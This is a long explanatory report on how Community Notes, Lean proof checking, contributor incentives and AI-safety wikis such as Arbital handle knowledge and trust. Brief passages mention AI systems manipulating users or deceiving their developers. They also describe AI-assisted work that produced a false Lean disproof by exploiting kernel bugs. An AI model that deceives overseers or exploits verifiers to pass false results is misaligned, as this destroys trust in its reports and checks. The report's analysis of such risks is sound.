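X's own system, the Community Writer, does most of the work. It uses two versions of Grok to research posts and draft notes. Other models predict which drafts will succeed, and the system withdraws a note if its first few ratings suggest that it will fail. These are its shares of activity on Community Notes in June 2026:

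| Measure | Community Writer's share |
|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% |
| Ratings used | 22% |
| Notes shown to the public | 52% |
| Views of notes shown to the public | 55% |

The number of notes shown per day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. AI notes seem to have supplemented people's notes more than they duplicated them. Among posts with a publicly shown note, 42% had no note from a person and 30% had none from an AI. Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. It could also mean that fewer people research a post once it has a note.

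*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* gives a less favourable comparison for a different AI writer. X showed 13% of its notes and 18% of human notes, and its successful notes took longer to appear than human notes, with a median of 7.4 hours. But raters rejected only 1.1% of the AI's notes as unhelpful, compared with 4.1% of human notes. The AI was at a disadvantage in this test because it submitted its notes later and so collected fewer ratings. The Community Writer has largely overcome that problem by using a larger feed of posts, in which one post in ten appears within nine minutes of publication. When another writer also proposed a note on the same post, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time.

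None of these figures shows how many AI-written notes are true. The vaccine study predates AI-written notes, and both the Community Writer's training and X's measure of success are based on raters' approval. X's owner also builds Grok, so one company supplies about half the notes the public sees. The company has less control over Community Notes than over Grokipedia, because people outside the company rate the notes.

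### When both sides are wrong

The bridging formula uses only ratings, so note B would get the same score if it were false. Wojcik and colleagues recognised that a poorly sourced note might appeal to large groups by repeating what those groups already assumed. For example, a 2022 note saying that AI was very unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 would probably have appealed to both the superforecasters and the specialists in the existential risk tournament.

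The filters on raters could make such an error harder to correct. Someone who rightly rejects a popular misconception disagrees with the provisional label, and if that happens often enough, the algorithm ignores their ratings. AI writers trained on past approval may also learn to repeat misconceptions that both sides share.

The opposite error occurs when only one side accepts the truth. If note A were the correct one, bridging would hide it, although the old rule would have shown it. X could lower the threshold but would then also show more false partisan notes.

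Bridging also depends on the algorithm correctly identifying the opposing sides. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X still gives each person and note a single viewpoint number. A second number barely improved the predictions in 2022, when there was little data. But people may divide differently over AI than over most posts. If AI developers and their critics both include people from the left and the right, developers alone could give a note approval from across the political spectrum, and the algorithm might count that as agreement between opponents.

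### How a computer checks a proof

In formal mathematics, a computer checks whether a proof is valid, so raters aren't needed for this. Mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs in a language precise enough for the computer to check, most often Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began developing in 2013. Lean's main shared library, mathlib, grew from 15,000 to 140,000 lines of code in its first two years, with contributions from 73 people, according to *The Lean mathematical library* (2019).

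Contributors can use any method to find a proof, including an AI model. Lean must then produce a complete argument in its basic logic, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. For example, if a proof uses the theorem "if n² is even, then n is even", the kernel confirms that the library contains this theorem and that the proof has established that n² is even. Lean's reference manual explains that a bug in the tools that search for proofs can't let a false theorem through, because the kernel checks their output separately.

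Machine-checked proofs let mathematicians build on a stranger's work. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians have tended to rely on authors they know and journals they trust, because nobody can personally verify every result they need. Errors also don't accumulate along a chain of valid proofs, however long, whereas Forethought expected them to accumulate in software that traces the sources of ordinary claims.

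The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar used AI to produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The bug let a malicious program prove any statement. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving a report, according to a postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A separately written checker called nanoda did not have this bug, but according to Lean's release notes (2026), Kumar showed how one proof could exploit both the Lean bug and a different one in nanoda. In September the developers fixed three more kernel flaws that AI-assisted testing had found.

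These flaws matter most when someone is trying to cheat, and running several independent checkers makes cheating harder. Mathematicians already depend on such checks for proofs that no one could read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the nonprofit behind Lean ran the code through its checker and announced "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

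### What people still have to review

Lean's kernel can't check whether a formal theorem means what its author says it means. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a contributor carelessly defined "prime" to include every odd number, the formal version would have a one-line proof, because any even number n is 1 + (n − 1) and both parts are odd. Lean would correctly accept this proof, but the proof wouldn't settle Goldbach's conjecture.

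People therefore have to read the statement and every definition it depends on, though not the proof. For high-risk cases, Lean's guide to validating proofs recommends writing the statement separately in a trusted setting, so that the person or AI supplying the proof can't alter it. Reviewers also need to know which axioms a proof assumes. In advice on Lean's discussion forum about proofs from strangers and AI, Rute (2025) wrote that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

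This can make a huge review manageable. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the first part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for equations physicists use to describe most of the fundamental forces. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists checked that the formal statement matched the problem, but said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. The work still needed experts because only someone who knows the physics can judge whether the definitions are right.

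A correct theorem can also be useless to everyone else if it duplicates an existing one, has a name nobody will search for, or is too specific to use in other proofs. *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (2020) notes that logical consistency is easy to check but that people usually have to review whether a contribution fits the rest of the library. Mathlib therefore still needs editors to decide which correct contributions to keep. To avoid overloading these reviewers, its maintainers use programs called linters to detect common faults automatically, along with other measures that Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) describe in *Growing Mathlib*.

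*Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* (thequantummilkman) describes a growing backlog of proposed additions to mathlib, partly due to AI coding tools. Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin have proposed a separate library called "merely true", which could take AI-generated theorems without applying mathlib's quality standards. Users could still rely on the proofs but might struggle to find the right theorem. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) reports that AI can often fill gaps in a proof, which Lean marks with the word "sorry", but is less able to write material that others can reuse.

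### AI agents and the enormous theorem

The largest test of this method so far is a project by the company Axiom Math on the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry mathematically, and simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification lists every finite simple group and proves that the list is complete. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages.

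In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a complete version in Lean. The company's staff had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of code. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, count 2.05 million separate declarations, including definitions and theorems. The agents could work in parallel because each could build on a theorem's statement while another proved it. Lean's kernel rejects any proof that fails, so nobody has to know which agents are reliable.

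The work exposed errors that human readers had missed or left in print. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom separately counted 34 significant departures from the published proofs. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026), a key step in John Walter's 1986 proof was false, and the agents found a group for which it failed. Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon on a different proof, which required a new theorem based on Solomon's work from 1976. The classification itself turned out to be correct.

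This is strong evidence that machine checking can find errors that experts missed for decades. The checker found them because a proof in Lean can't skip a step, whereas a human reader may accept a gap that seems plausible. Someone who knows the subject must still confirm that Axiom correctly defined the 26 exceptional groups and the infinite families on the list, and people will need to help future users find what they want among two million declarations.

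Other projects are applying the method to shared reference works. Mathematicians have been contributing to the Stacks Project, an open reference on algebra and geometry, since 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents turned the project's roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses thousands of agents to build a library of formal textbooks.

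Prove2Me comes closest to the crowdsourced knowledge base that earlier proposals described. People and AI agents can both add to a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. This is like an argument map in which a computer checks every "supports" link. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform, reports that Claude used it to produce, in 11 days, the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The reported proof has about 30,000 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code, more than five times the size of mathlib.

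### Which claims suit each method

Bridging works best for short factual claims that an ordinary person can check by opening a link. If someone posts a photograph of a 2019 flood as evidence of this week's storm, a note can link to the original. The main danger is that people will judge the note by whom it embarrasses, and bridging addresses that problem. Bridging is much less suitable for claims that take expertise to check or that nobody can check yet.

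Proof checking suits claims that follow logically from agreed definitions and assumptions, including some outside pure mathematics. Mehta notes that engineers use formal verification to check chip designs and that researchers in France have used it to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits.

The claim "This AI model is safe to release" suits neither method. A rater can't settle it by opening a link, because the evidence may be confidential test results or may not exist until people have used the model for months. To prove it, someone would first have to define "safe" formally, and much of the disagreement is about that definition. If the definition left out manipulation, for instance, there could be a valid proof that a model is "safe" even though it manipulates its users. Even with a good definition, the proof would need assumptions about how people will use the model and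 how it will behave in situations unlike its tests, and Lean would accept those assumptions as axioms without checking whether they are true.

Formalising the broader argument about extinction would have the same limitation. Lean could confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but the sceptics and worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up project disagreed mainly about the premises. If a bridging algorithm treated those two groups as its sides, it would favour statements that both accepted, such as the prediction that AI will probably outperform people in most fields by 2100, and leave out the claims they most needed to resolve.

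Both methods suit some parts of the AI safety debate. A Community Note could correct a post that misquotes a company's safety report, and a proof could show that the software isolating a model from the internet has no flaw of a specified kind, provided the hardware works as described. But neither raters nor a proof checker can supply the evidence needed to judge whether a model will deceive its developers or whether today's safeguards will work on its successor.

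## Why people contribute and why they stop: incentive theory and field experiments

Volunteers write and rate Community Notes. Economists call the notes a public good because anyone can read them for free and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. People tend to supply too little of a public good because each contributor gets only a small part of the benefit.

Suppose an engineer could write a good entry on a safety test in three hours, and she values that time at $150. If the entry saved 1,000 readers $1 worth of time each, it would be worth $1,000 to them, so somebody should write it. But the engineer would be $150 worse off unless she got something in return.

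The problem arises even inside companies. Xerox's service engineers share repair tips through a system called Eureka, which has saved the company more than $100 million. Yet only about 20% of the engineers had submitted a tip that passed validation, according to Chen, Farzan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods*. Their model of a contributor's choice shows what else she might get. In slightly simplified form, someone who puts an amount yᵢ of their available time Tᵢ into a resource of total size y with n readers gets

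v(n)f(y) + w(n)yᵢ − c(yᵢ) + r(Tᵢ − yᵢ).

The first term is the value the contributor places on readers having the resource. The second is the private benefit of contributing, such as reputation or the pleasure of helping, which grows with the audience. The function c measures how burdensome the effort is, and r is what the contributor would gain by spending the same time elsewhere. Because f flattens as the resource grows, another hour's work adds little to a large encyclopedia, and a mature project has to rely mainly on private benefits. Losing readers weakens both reasons to contribute.

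*Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) lists private benefits that research has found people get from contributing to question-and-answer sites, including getting their own questions answered, practising a skill, impressing employers, building a reputation and enjoying helping others. Most people don't find these enough to become regulars. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) found that about 95% of the people who posted on the programming site Stack Overflow in the year before ChatGPT's release did so fewer than ten times. A new wiki has less to offer, because its contributors may get no comments and may not know whether anyone reads their work. Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI safety, ran short of writers.

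### Paying for honesty when an event will settle the question

An operator who pays for contributions also has to make sure that people don't earn more by saying something they don't believe. This is easiest with forecasts. Suppose a platform pays $10 × (1 − (q − o)²), where q is the reported probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This turns the Brier score into a payment. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% can expect these amounts:

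| Reported probability | Pay if it happens | Pay if it doesn't | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| 70% | $9.10 | $5.10 | $7.90 |
| 90% | $9.90 | $1.90 | $7.50 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $0.00 | $7.00 |

As with the Brier score itself, forecasters always do best by reporting the probability they believe. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Some formulas look just as fair but lack this property. If the platform paid $10 × (1 − |q − o|), a forecaster who believed the probability was 70% would expect to earn $5.80 on average by reporting 70% and $7.00 by reporting 100%.

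It costs more to get people to put in effort than to get them to report honestly. Someone who knows nothing about a question can report 50% and collect $7.50. If an hour's reading would move that person to either 10% or 90%, their expected pay would rise to $9.10, a gain of $1.60 for the hour. A contest that pays only the winner can also weaken the incentive to be honest. A forecaster who expects to finish tenth by reporting honestly has a better chance of winning by exaggerating and hoping to be lucky.

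### Paying for answers that nothing will settle

Many entries in an argument map, such as a judgement that a reply answers an objection, have no outcome to score against. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a way to pay for such judgements, which they called peer prediction. The operator treats each person's answer as a forecast of what somebody else will say and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule.

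Suppose that half of all replies answer the objection, and that a careful reader judges this correctly 80% of the time. If one reader thinks a reply succeeds, there is a 68% chance that a second will agree (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the first thinks it fails, there is a 32% chance that the second will think it succeeds. The operator therefore converts "yes" into a forecast of 68% and "no" into a forecast of 32%, and pays by the $10 formula above. A reader who thinks the reply succeeds expects $7.82 for saying so and $6.53 for lying, as long as the other reader is honest.

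But two readers who agree to say "yes" to everything get $8.98 each without reading anything. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published a remedy in 2013. It pays people according to how often their answers match on the same item, minus how often they match on different items. Honest readers would match 68% of the time on the same item and 50% of the time on different items, for a score of 0.18. Readers who always say "yes" would match 100% of the time in both cases and score 0.

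Contributors can still coordinate on an obvious feature such as length. Suppose half the replies are long, and two readers say "yes" to every long one and "no" to the rest. They always agree on the same item, and their answers to two different items match half the time, so they score 0.5, almost three times the score for careful reading. An operator can discourage this by having trusted experts check a random sample of the answers, but this brings back some of the work that peer prediction was supposed to save.

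The peer prediction in this example also requires the operator to know how often replies succeed and how reliable readers are. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, does without that knowledge by asking people for a prediction as well as an answer. Each person says what they think and estimates what share of the group will give each answer. Someone who gives answer k scores

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ),

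where x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it, and yⱼ is this person's own prediction for answer j. The first part rewards an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The second part is a penalty for inaccurate predictions, and is zero for a perfect one.

Suppose a large group considers whether an experiment is convincing evidence that a language model deceives its users:

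| | People who answer "yes" | People who answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group | 40% | 60% |
| Their prediction of the "yes" share | 35% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of all predictions for their answer | 25% | 74% |
| Score for the answer | 0.47 | −0.20 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.01 | −0.10 |

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as some evidence of what others think, which is why the two groups' predictions differ. Someone who finds the experiment convincing therefore expects the rest of the group to underestimate how many others do, so "yes" looks like the highest-scoring answer. Prelec proved that honesty is a person's best strategy when everyone else is honest, the group is large, and its members reason by probability from the same starting beliefs. Contributors to a public website may have very different starting beliefs.

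Coordination is a problem here too. With this formula, an honest group's scores always average zero. If everyone instead answered "yes" without looking at the experiment, and predicted that everyone would, they would all score zero. The group would get the same average score for a worthless answer, without anyone having to do the reading.

### Awards and upvotes

Payment formulas can improve people's judgements about entries, but somebody has to write the entries first. Field experiments have tested cheaper ways to keep volunteers writing. In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) gave awards to randomly chosen newcomers on the German Wikipedia. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, Gallus screened the new editors to exclude vandals, advertisers and people who had been active only briefly. About 370 remained each month, and 150 of them got an "Edelweiss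 with Star", a small picture and a message on their talk page. Respected editors backed the scheme by name. Nobody told the winners they had been chosen at random, and the other newcomers probably never knew the award existed.

The comparison covered 1,617 winners and 2,390 other newcomers. These are the shares who made at least one edit in each period:

| Period after the award | Winners | Others |
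|---|---|---|
| First month | 42% | 35% |
| First quarter | 52% | 47% |
| Second quarter | 34% | 31% |
| Third quarter | 27% | 24% |
| Fourth quarter | 26% | 23% |
| Fifth quarter (difference not significant) | 21% | 20% |

The effect lasted about a year, which is impressive for a picture that brought no money and was attached to a pseudonym. Some of the extra activity was thank-you messages, but when Gallus excluded the award's page and editors' own pages, the gap in the first month was still five percentage points. Winners were also more likely to join discussions on talk pages (19% against 13%), which suggests they had begun to feel part of the community. Some winners later received higher awards that weren't random, so the first award may not have directly caused all of the long-run effect. Giving the award to everyone would also make it lose its value.

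In the summer and autumn of 2022, Wachs and colleagues secretly gave upvotes to randomly chosen new questions on Stack Overflow and followed 22,856 people who had posted questions. Within four weeks, 28.8% of those who received an extra upvote had asked another question, compared with 27.1% of the rest. The effect on helping others was larger, with 18.4% answering someone else's question, compared with 16.3% of the rest. A second upvote made no further difference.

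The effect on asking faded within 12 weeks, but the effect on answering lasted. Upvotes make a question more visible, so more of the people who received them got an answer, and getting an answer seems to explain much of their later willingness to help strangers. This suggests that a new knowledge base should focus more on getting every newcomer a useful reply than on badges. About a third of the intended sample was missing, mainly because people had deleted their questions, but the results held under worst-case assumptions about the missing data.

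### Inviting experts

Neither experiment involved specialists, whom a knowledge base on AI safety would need. Chen and colleagues emailed 3,974 academic economists, asking them to comment on Wikipedia articles close to their own research. They randomly varied the emails in two ways. Some emails gave only the average number of views of a Wikipedia article, while others added that the recommended articles got more than twice as many. Some also said that the articles were likely to cite the economist's work, and some of those promised public acknowledgement as well.

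With the plainest email, 45% of the economists said they were willing. In an earlier, unpublished experiment, two of the researchers invited 9,532 psychologists to review Wikipedia articles, and only 2% responded positively. The invitations and the professions both differed, so the gap can't be attributed to any one cause, but it suggests how much the approach to experts can matter.

The most effective email to economists raised their willingness to contribute from 45% to 51%. The 2020 working paper attributed this increase to the prospect of being cited, while the published version, *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods* (Chen, Farzan and colleagues, 2024), attributes it to a signal that the article matched the economist's expertise. Telling economists that an article is likely to cite them could well convey both. More importantly, none of the messages significantly changed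 what the economists actually contributed. Measuring an appeal to experts by how many agree to contribute may therefore overestimate its effect.

Economists wrote longer and better comments when the article was closer to their own work. This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't randomise how well articles matched, but a randomised study by Cosley and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their program SuggestBot recommended articles to existing Wikipedia editors, and recommendations based on an editor's past work led to nearly four times as many edits as random ones.

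### When the readers disappear

In October 2005 the Chinese government blocked access to the Chinese Wikipedia from mainland China. Editors in places such as Taiwan and Singapore could still edit, but they had lost a large part of their audience. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, found that these editors cut their contributions by 42.8% on average. This contradicts the traditional prediction that people contribute more to a public good when the group is smaller, because they can't count on others to do the work.

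Zhang and Zhu conclude that contributors get a social benefit from having an audience. The block is good evidence of causation because the government didn't impose it in response to what the unblocked editors were doing. However, it removed fellow editors as well as readers, so the remaining editors had fewer edits and talk-page comments to respond to. Contributions might fall less in a project that lost readers but kept all its editors.

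A larger resource can also attract contributions. Chen and colleagues report that Hinnosaar and colleagues added text to randomly chosen Wikipedia articles on Spanish cities. Over the next two years, other people added more to those articles than to similar ones, but then the effect disappeared. Founders of an empty knowledge base could therefore write a good set of entries before inviting volunteers, though the effect may not last.

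### Whether cash drives volunteers away

Small payments can make volunteers do less. In an experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000, students went from door to door collecting for charity. Those promised 1% of the takings collected about a third less than those promised nothing. Those promised 10% collected only slightly less than the unpaid students. A common explanation is that a small fee makes a good deed feel like a badly paid job. Wachs and colleagues cite this experiment and a 2018 study of online reviews as evidence that money tends to crowd out the wish to help.

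Collecting for charity is very different from writing an encyclopedia, and the result is mostly a reason to avoid token payments to people who would have worked for nothing. It doesn't show that wages fail. AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI risk, has paid people to write, and IARPA had to abandon its test of reasoning platforms after too many largely unpaid volunteers dropped out. The safest use of money is probably to hire people for jobs that volunteers avoid, such as checking old references, rather than to pay for work that volunteers already do.

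AI companies are now competing for the same experts. Wikimedia Foundation's *Global Trends 2026* (2026) describes a growing market that pays doctors, scientists and lawyers to train commercial AI models. In the contributor's model above, this raises r, the value of doing something else, because a physician who can sell an hour to an AI company gives up more by spending it on Wikipedia.

### What AI assistants have done to Stack Overflow

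Chatbots also reduce the need to ask other people questions. Stack Overflow was already losing users before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and then lost them much faster. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025, using an AI model to sort a sample of 54,600 by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The drop in easier questions was concentrated in popular subjects, where a model would have had plenty of training text.

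These are shares of a shrinking total. If the number of new questions fell by more than about 72%, the number of advanced questions fell too, even though they made up more than half of those still being asked. The shares therefore show that AI replaced the easy questions first, but not that people kept contributing difficult ones at the old rate.

Losing easy questions to chatbots has some benefit. Many beginners ask things that the archive already answers, and a chatbot answers them immediately, without lecturing them on the site's rules. But a private chat leaves nothing for the next person to find, and nobody else can see the answer and correct it. AI companies also depend on such archives. The Pile, a widely used collection of training text, contains about 3.4 times as much material from Stack Overflow and its sister sites as from Wikipedia, according to Wachs and colleagues.

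AI has also changed who answers. Kim and colleagues compared the year before ChatGPT's release with the year after and found that people who had mainly asked questions now asked fewer and answered more. Their answers became more like ChatGPT's, but askers accepted a smaller share of them. People who had mainly answered questions now answered fewer, and askers accepted a larger share of their answers. Some of this switching might have happened anyway, because the researchers sorted users by their behaviour in the first year, and people picked for an unusual year tend to be more typical the next. That wouldn't explain the growing resemblance to ChatGPT. Wikipedia's editors similarly find that AI helps newcomers produce more text without making it more acceptable.

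### Wikipedia's missing visitors

Wikipedia is losing readers too, though nobody knows exactly how fast. According to Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen about 8% from the same months of 2024. Bots viewed pages more than 88 billion times in 2025. Wikimedia Foundation's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026), published in November, confirms that human readership is falling, especially from search engines, but gives no new figure. Many bots disguise themselves as people. The Foundation improved its detection in March 2025 and June 2026, which lowered the reported number of human views. It deletes detailed logs after 90 days to protect readers' privacy, so it can't apply the newest method to earlier years.

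According to the Wikimedia Foundation, readers name search summaries and chatbots as the main reasons they visit Wikipedia less. One estimate of the effect of search summaries alone is fairly small. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that University of Washington researchers found that Google's AI Overviews had reduced visits from search by about 5%. Google disputes their measure.

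The number of active editors across the Foundation's projects is also falling, though it has grown somewhat on Wikidata and the media library Wikimedia Commons. New registrations fell by 6.7% in the year to April 2026, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikipedia’s account creation process is broken* (2026). AI can't be the only cause, because registrations have been declining since 2019. On a phone, readers had to open a menu, choose "Log in" and scroll to the bottom of the page to find out they could create an account.

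Wikimedia Foundation's *Making it easier to join Wikipedia* (2026) reports two randomised tests of simple fixes. A visible account button on the mobile site increased registrations by about 20%. In the second test, with about 387,000 participants on ten Wikipedias, a clearer message to people who tried to edit without an account made them 27% more likely to create a permanent account and 16% less likely to use a temporary one. Part of the gain therefore came from people who would have edited anyway. Neither test detected a change in the share of useful edits. The tests didn't show whether the extra people were still editing months later, but these gains are large compared with a 6.7% annual decline, and the changes cost very little.

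The block of Chinese Wikipedia suggests that a shrinking audience will discourage editors, but the 42.8% drop in contributions that followed is a poor guide to how much. The block removed a large part of the audience suddenly, whereas Wikipedia's audience is now shrinking gradually. Editors' work also still reaches people through chatbots and search summaries, but editors can't see those readers in the page statistics, and the readers can't correct an article or thank its author. AI companies could partly reconnect readers with editors by naming Wikipedia and sending readers to it, as the Wikimedia Foundation asks websites and apps to do.

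### Letting AI do the tedious work

Supporters of new knowledge bases reply that a shortage of volunteers matters less once AI can write the entries and people only have to judge them. The best evidence comes from Community Notes, which has shown many more notes since it introduced AI writers, while people still do all the rating. Judging a short note takes a minute or two, and raters can see the result on a post that thousands of people are reading.

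Judging entries can also be more tedious than writing them, as it is for Wikipedia editors who check the citations in AI-written articles. Ratings, like entries, are a public good, and even Community Notes doesn't get enough of them. If AI produces entries faster than people can assess them, projects will be short of reviewers instead of writers.

Sites also need new reviewers. In the upvote experiment, people who got help with a question became more likely to help others, and a programmer who asks a chatbot instead never takes that first step. People have also started contributing to Wikipedia by making small corrections. One award winner in the German experiment had intended only to fix things now and then, but the award encouraged them to start their first article. If a site gives all its simple tasks to AI, it may have few experienced members left to review after some years.

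This matters less where software can check the answer. Lean can check a proof without a crowd, and AI forecasters have caught up with the best human teams on short-run questions. People are hardest to replace on questions that neither events nor a program can settle, and payment formulas are also easiest to cheat on those questions.

The experiment with economists came close to testing this division of labour, because the researchers asked them to comment on existing articles rather than write new ones. The researchers posted the resulting 1,097 comments on the articles' talk pages, where someone still had to act on them. An AI agent could find the best-matched expert for each entry, turn the expert's comment into a proposed edit and later report how many people had read the result. Nobody has tested whether experts would keep contributing under this arrangement.

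## Case reports: wikis and debate maps built for AI safety

Specialists in AI risk have been trying to build shared reference works since at least 2012, usually by asking the same small circle of experts and enthusiasts to write for them. Most accounts of these projects come from the people who ran them. Founders forget things and have reputations to protect, and nobody has repeated a project with one feature changed, so the accounts are better evidence of what happened than of why. The fullest account, by the founder of Arbital, consists largely of admissions of failure, which are more credible than claims of success.

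### The scholarly wiki of 2012

*A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* (2012) proposed a wiki of about 110 articles for educated non-specialists. Its author, Luke Muehlhauser, ran the Singularity Institute, a research nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At the time, most research on AI risk existed only in the heads and private documents of a few people. To get a clear picture, a newcomer had to read several books and hundreds of articles and posts, work out the missing steps, and then spend dozens of hours talking to the leading experts. A long paper couldn't solve this, because readers have different objections. On a wiki, someone who already expected advanced AI soon could go straight to the article on whether people could keep it confined. Only selected authors would be able to create or edit articles.

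The institute expected to spend $384,000 on part-time remote writers over two years, $48,000 on its own staff's time and $30,000 on the website. That comes to $462,000, or about $4,200 per article.

Readers doubted that the wiki would be maintained. One pointed out that the internet has many abandoned wikis. Another, who ran a private wiki for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said it hadn't been a great success and wasn't confident that enough people had the time to sustain a public one. Muehlhauser replied that the Oxford wiki had lacked a budget. He had no hope of relying entirely on volunteers, because far fewer than 20% of the people who offered to help ended up being useful. Muehlhauser's institute may have been partly at fault, since a reader who offered a large amount of free time in the same discussion said it had not replied to several earlier offers.

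Wei Dai, another reader, suggested improving LessWrong's existing wiki instead, and the institute did so. *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki* (2012) announced the new and expanded articles that November and thanked 11 people for their work. It described the articles as preparation for the more ambitious wiki, which never appeared. Years later, a commenter on the original proposal asked why nobody had built that wiki, since research on the subject was still scattered and hard for newcomers to navigate.

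The comments on the November announcement show how much depended on a few people. One reader listed 12 more articles that the wiki needed. One volunteer wrote seven of them and another wrote one, and four were still unwritten when the list was last updated.

### Arbital

In 2014 the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took an idea for a successor to Wikipedia to a programmer, Alexei Andreev. Andreev looked into earlier attempts to organise knowledge online, found that practically all of them were dead, and declined. He changed his mind in January 2015. Yudkowsky designed the product, Andreev wrote the code, and they planned to make a lot of money from it. They meant to solve five problems, roughly in this order:

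1. **Explanations.** Each page would explain one concept, and the software would arrange pages into a course for each reader.
2. **Debate.** Good discussion of a topic would take place in one location instead of being spread over many blogs.
3. **Notifications.** Readers and writers would hear about new replies, pages and proposed edits that concerned them.
4. **Rating.** The system would work out which pages and comments were good, even when people tried to cheat.
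5. **Karma.** Contributors would have scores that affected what they could do, and the designers would have to decide whether a reputation in mathematics should count in art.

Arbital never got far with the last two, which are the hard problems for any knowledge base that relies on credibility scores. The team's early work was mostly on explanations. Authors could mark a page as teaching some concepts and requiring others, so a reader who wanted to learn Bayes' rule but didn't know about odds would get a page on odds first. This required many pages on closely related concepts, and the team spent a long time adjusting a set of about 30.

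Arbital's founders mainly wanted to explain AI safety, but they thought a site full of AI safety articles, mostly by Yudkowsky, would never win general acceptance. In 2016 they therefore concentrated on intuitive explanations of mathematics. Two more people joined the company that spring, and about nine investors put in $300,000 in August, most of them because of Yudkowsky. At its peak Arbital had about a dozen regular users who wrote a few pages every week. It had about 50 to 200 readers a day, most of them redirected from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem.

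By late 2016 the team had concluded that it couldn't build a large community around mathematics, and turned to debate. In *Arbital as single conversational locus*, Andreev and a colleague (posting as alexei and Eric B, 2016) argued that LessWrong's decline had left its community without a shared place for discussion, and that Arbital could become one. The new design centred on "claims", which were pages with a single proposition each. Users voted on a claim by giving a probability or a degree of agreement. Bloggers could use the same claim in several posts, so everyone could see where people agreed. The team had rejected the usual tree of arguments and rebuttals almost from the start, because it thought them hard to read and laborious to maintain.

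Andreev burned out at the beginning of 2017 and came back convinced that this wouldn't work either. The other two developers disagreed and left. Andreev spent the rest of the year on a blogging platform for mathematicians, burned out again, and closed the company.

### Why so few people wrote for Arbital

Andreev's explanation is that nearly everyone wanted to read intuitive explanations and almost nobody would write them. *What's up with Arbital?* (2017) describes the same problem with debate. People told Andreev they would love a debate platform, and it took him a while to realise that they imagined somebody else doing the writing while they read some of it and perhaps left a comment. Similarly, more of the economists invited to comment on Wikipedia said they were willing than actually did so.

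Readers of *What's up with Arbital?* suspected that Arbital had kept people out. One described it as an unpromoted, invitation-only platform whose owners were now surprised that too few people had contributed. Andreev replied that anyone could open an account by then. But a visitor to somebody's page could only propose a comment, which the page's owner had to approve, because the team had worried too early about trolls. Another reader searched LessWrong for links to Arbital and found none outside LessWrong's own wiki. (The search missed at least one.)

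Andreev agreed that the team had probably made a mistake about openness, though he wasn't sure when. He thought a bigger problem was that the team had never decided what users should do once they arrived. He also pointed out that the team had approached people who already blogged a lot and were excited about the platform. If they wouldn't write, less enthusiastic people would have been even less likely to.

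That reply is weaker than it looks, because a low rate of contribution among many visitors can produce more writers than a high rate among a few. A site would gain a hundred writers if 1% of 10,000 ordinary visitors contributed, but only ten if 10% of 100 invited bloggers did. Only a small fraction of Wikipedia's readers write for it, and that is enough to keep it going.

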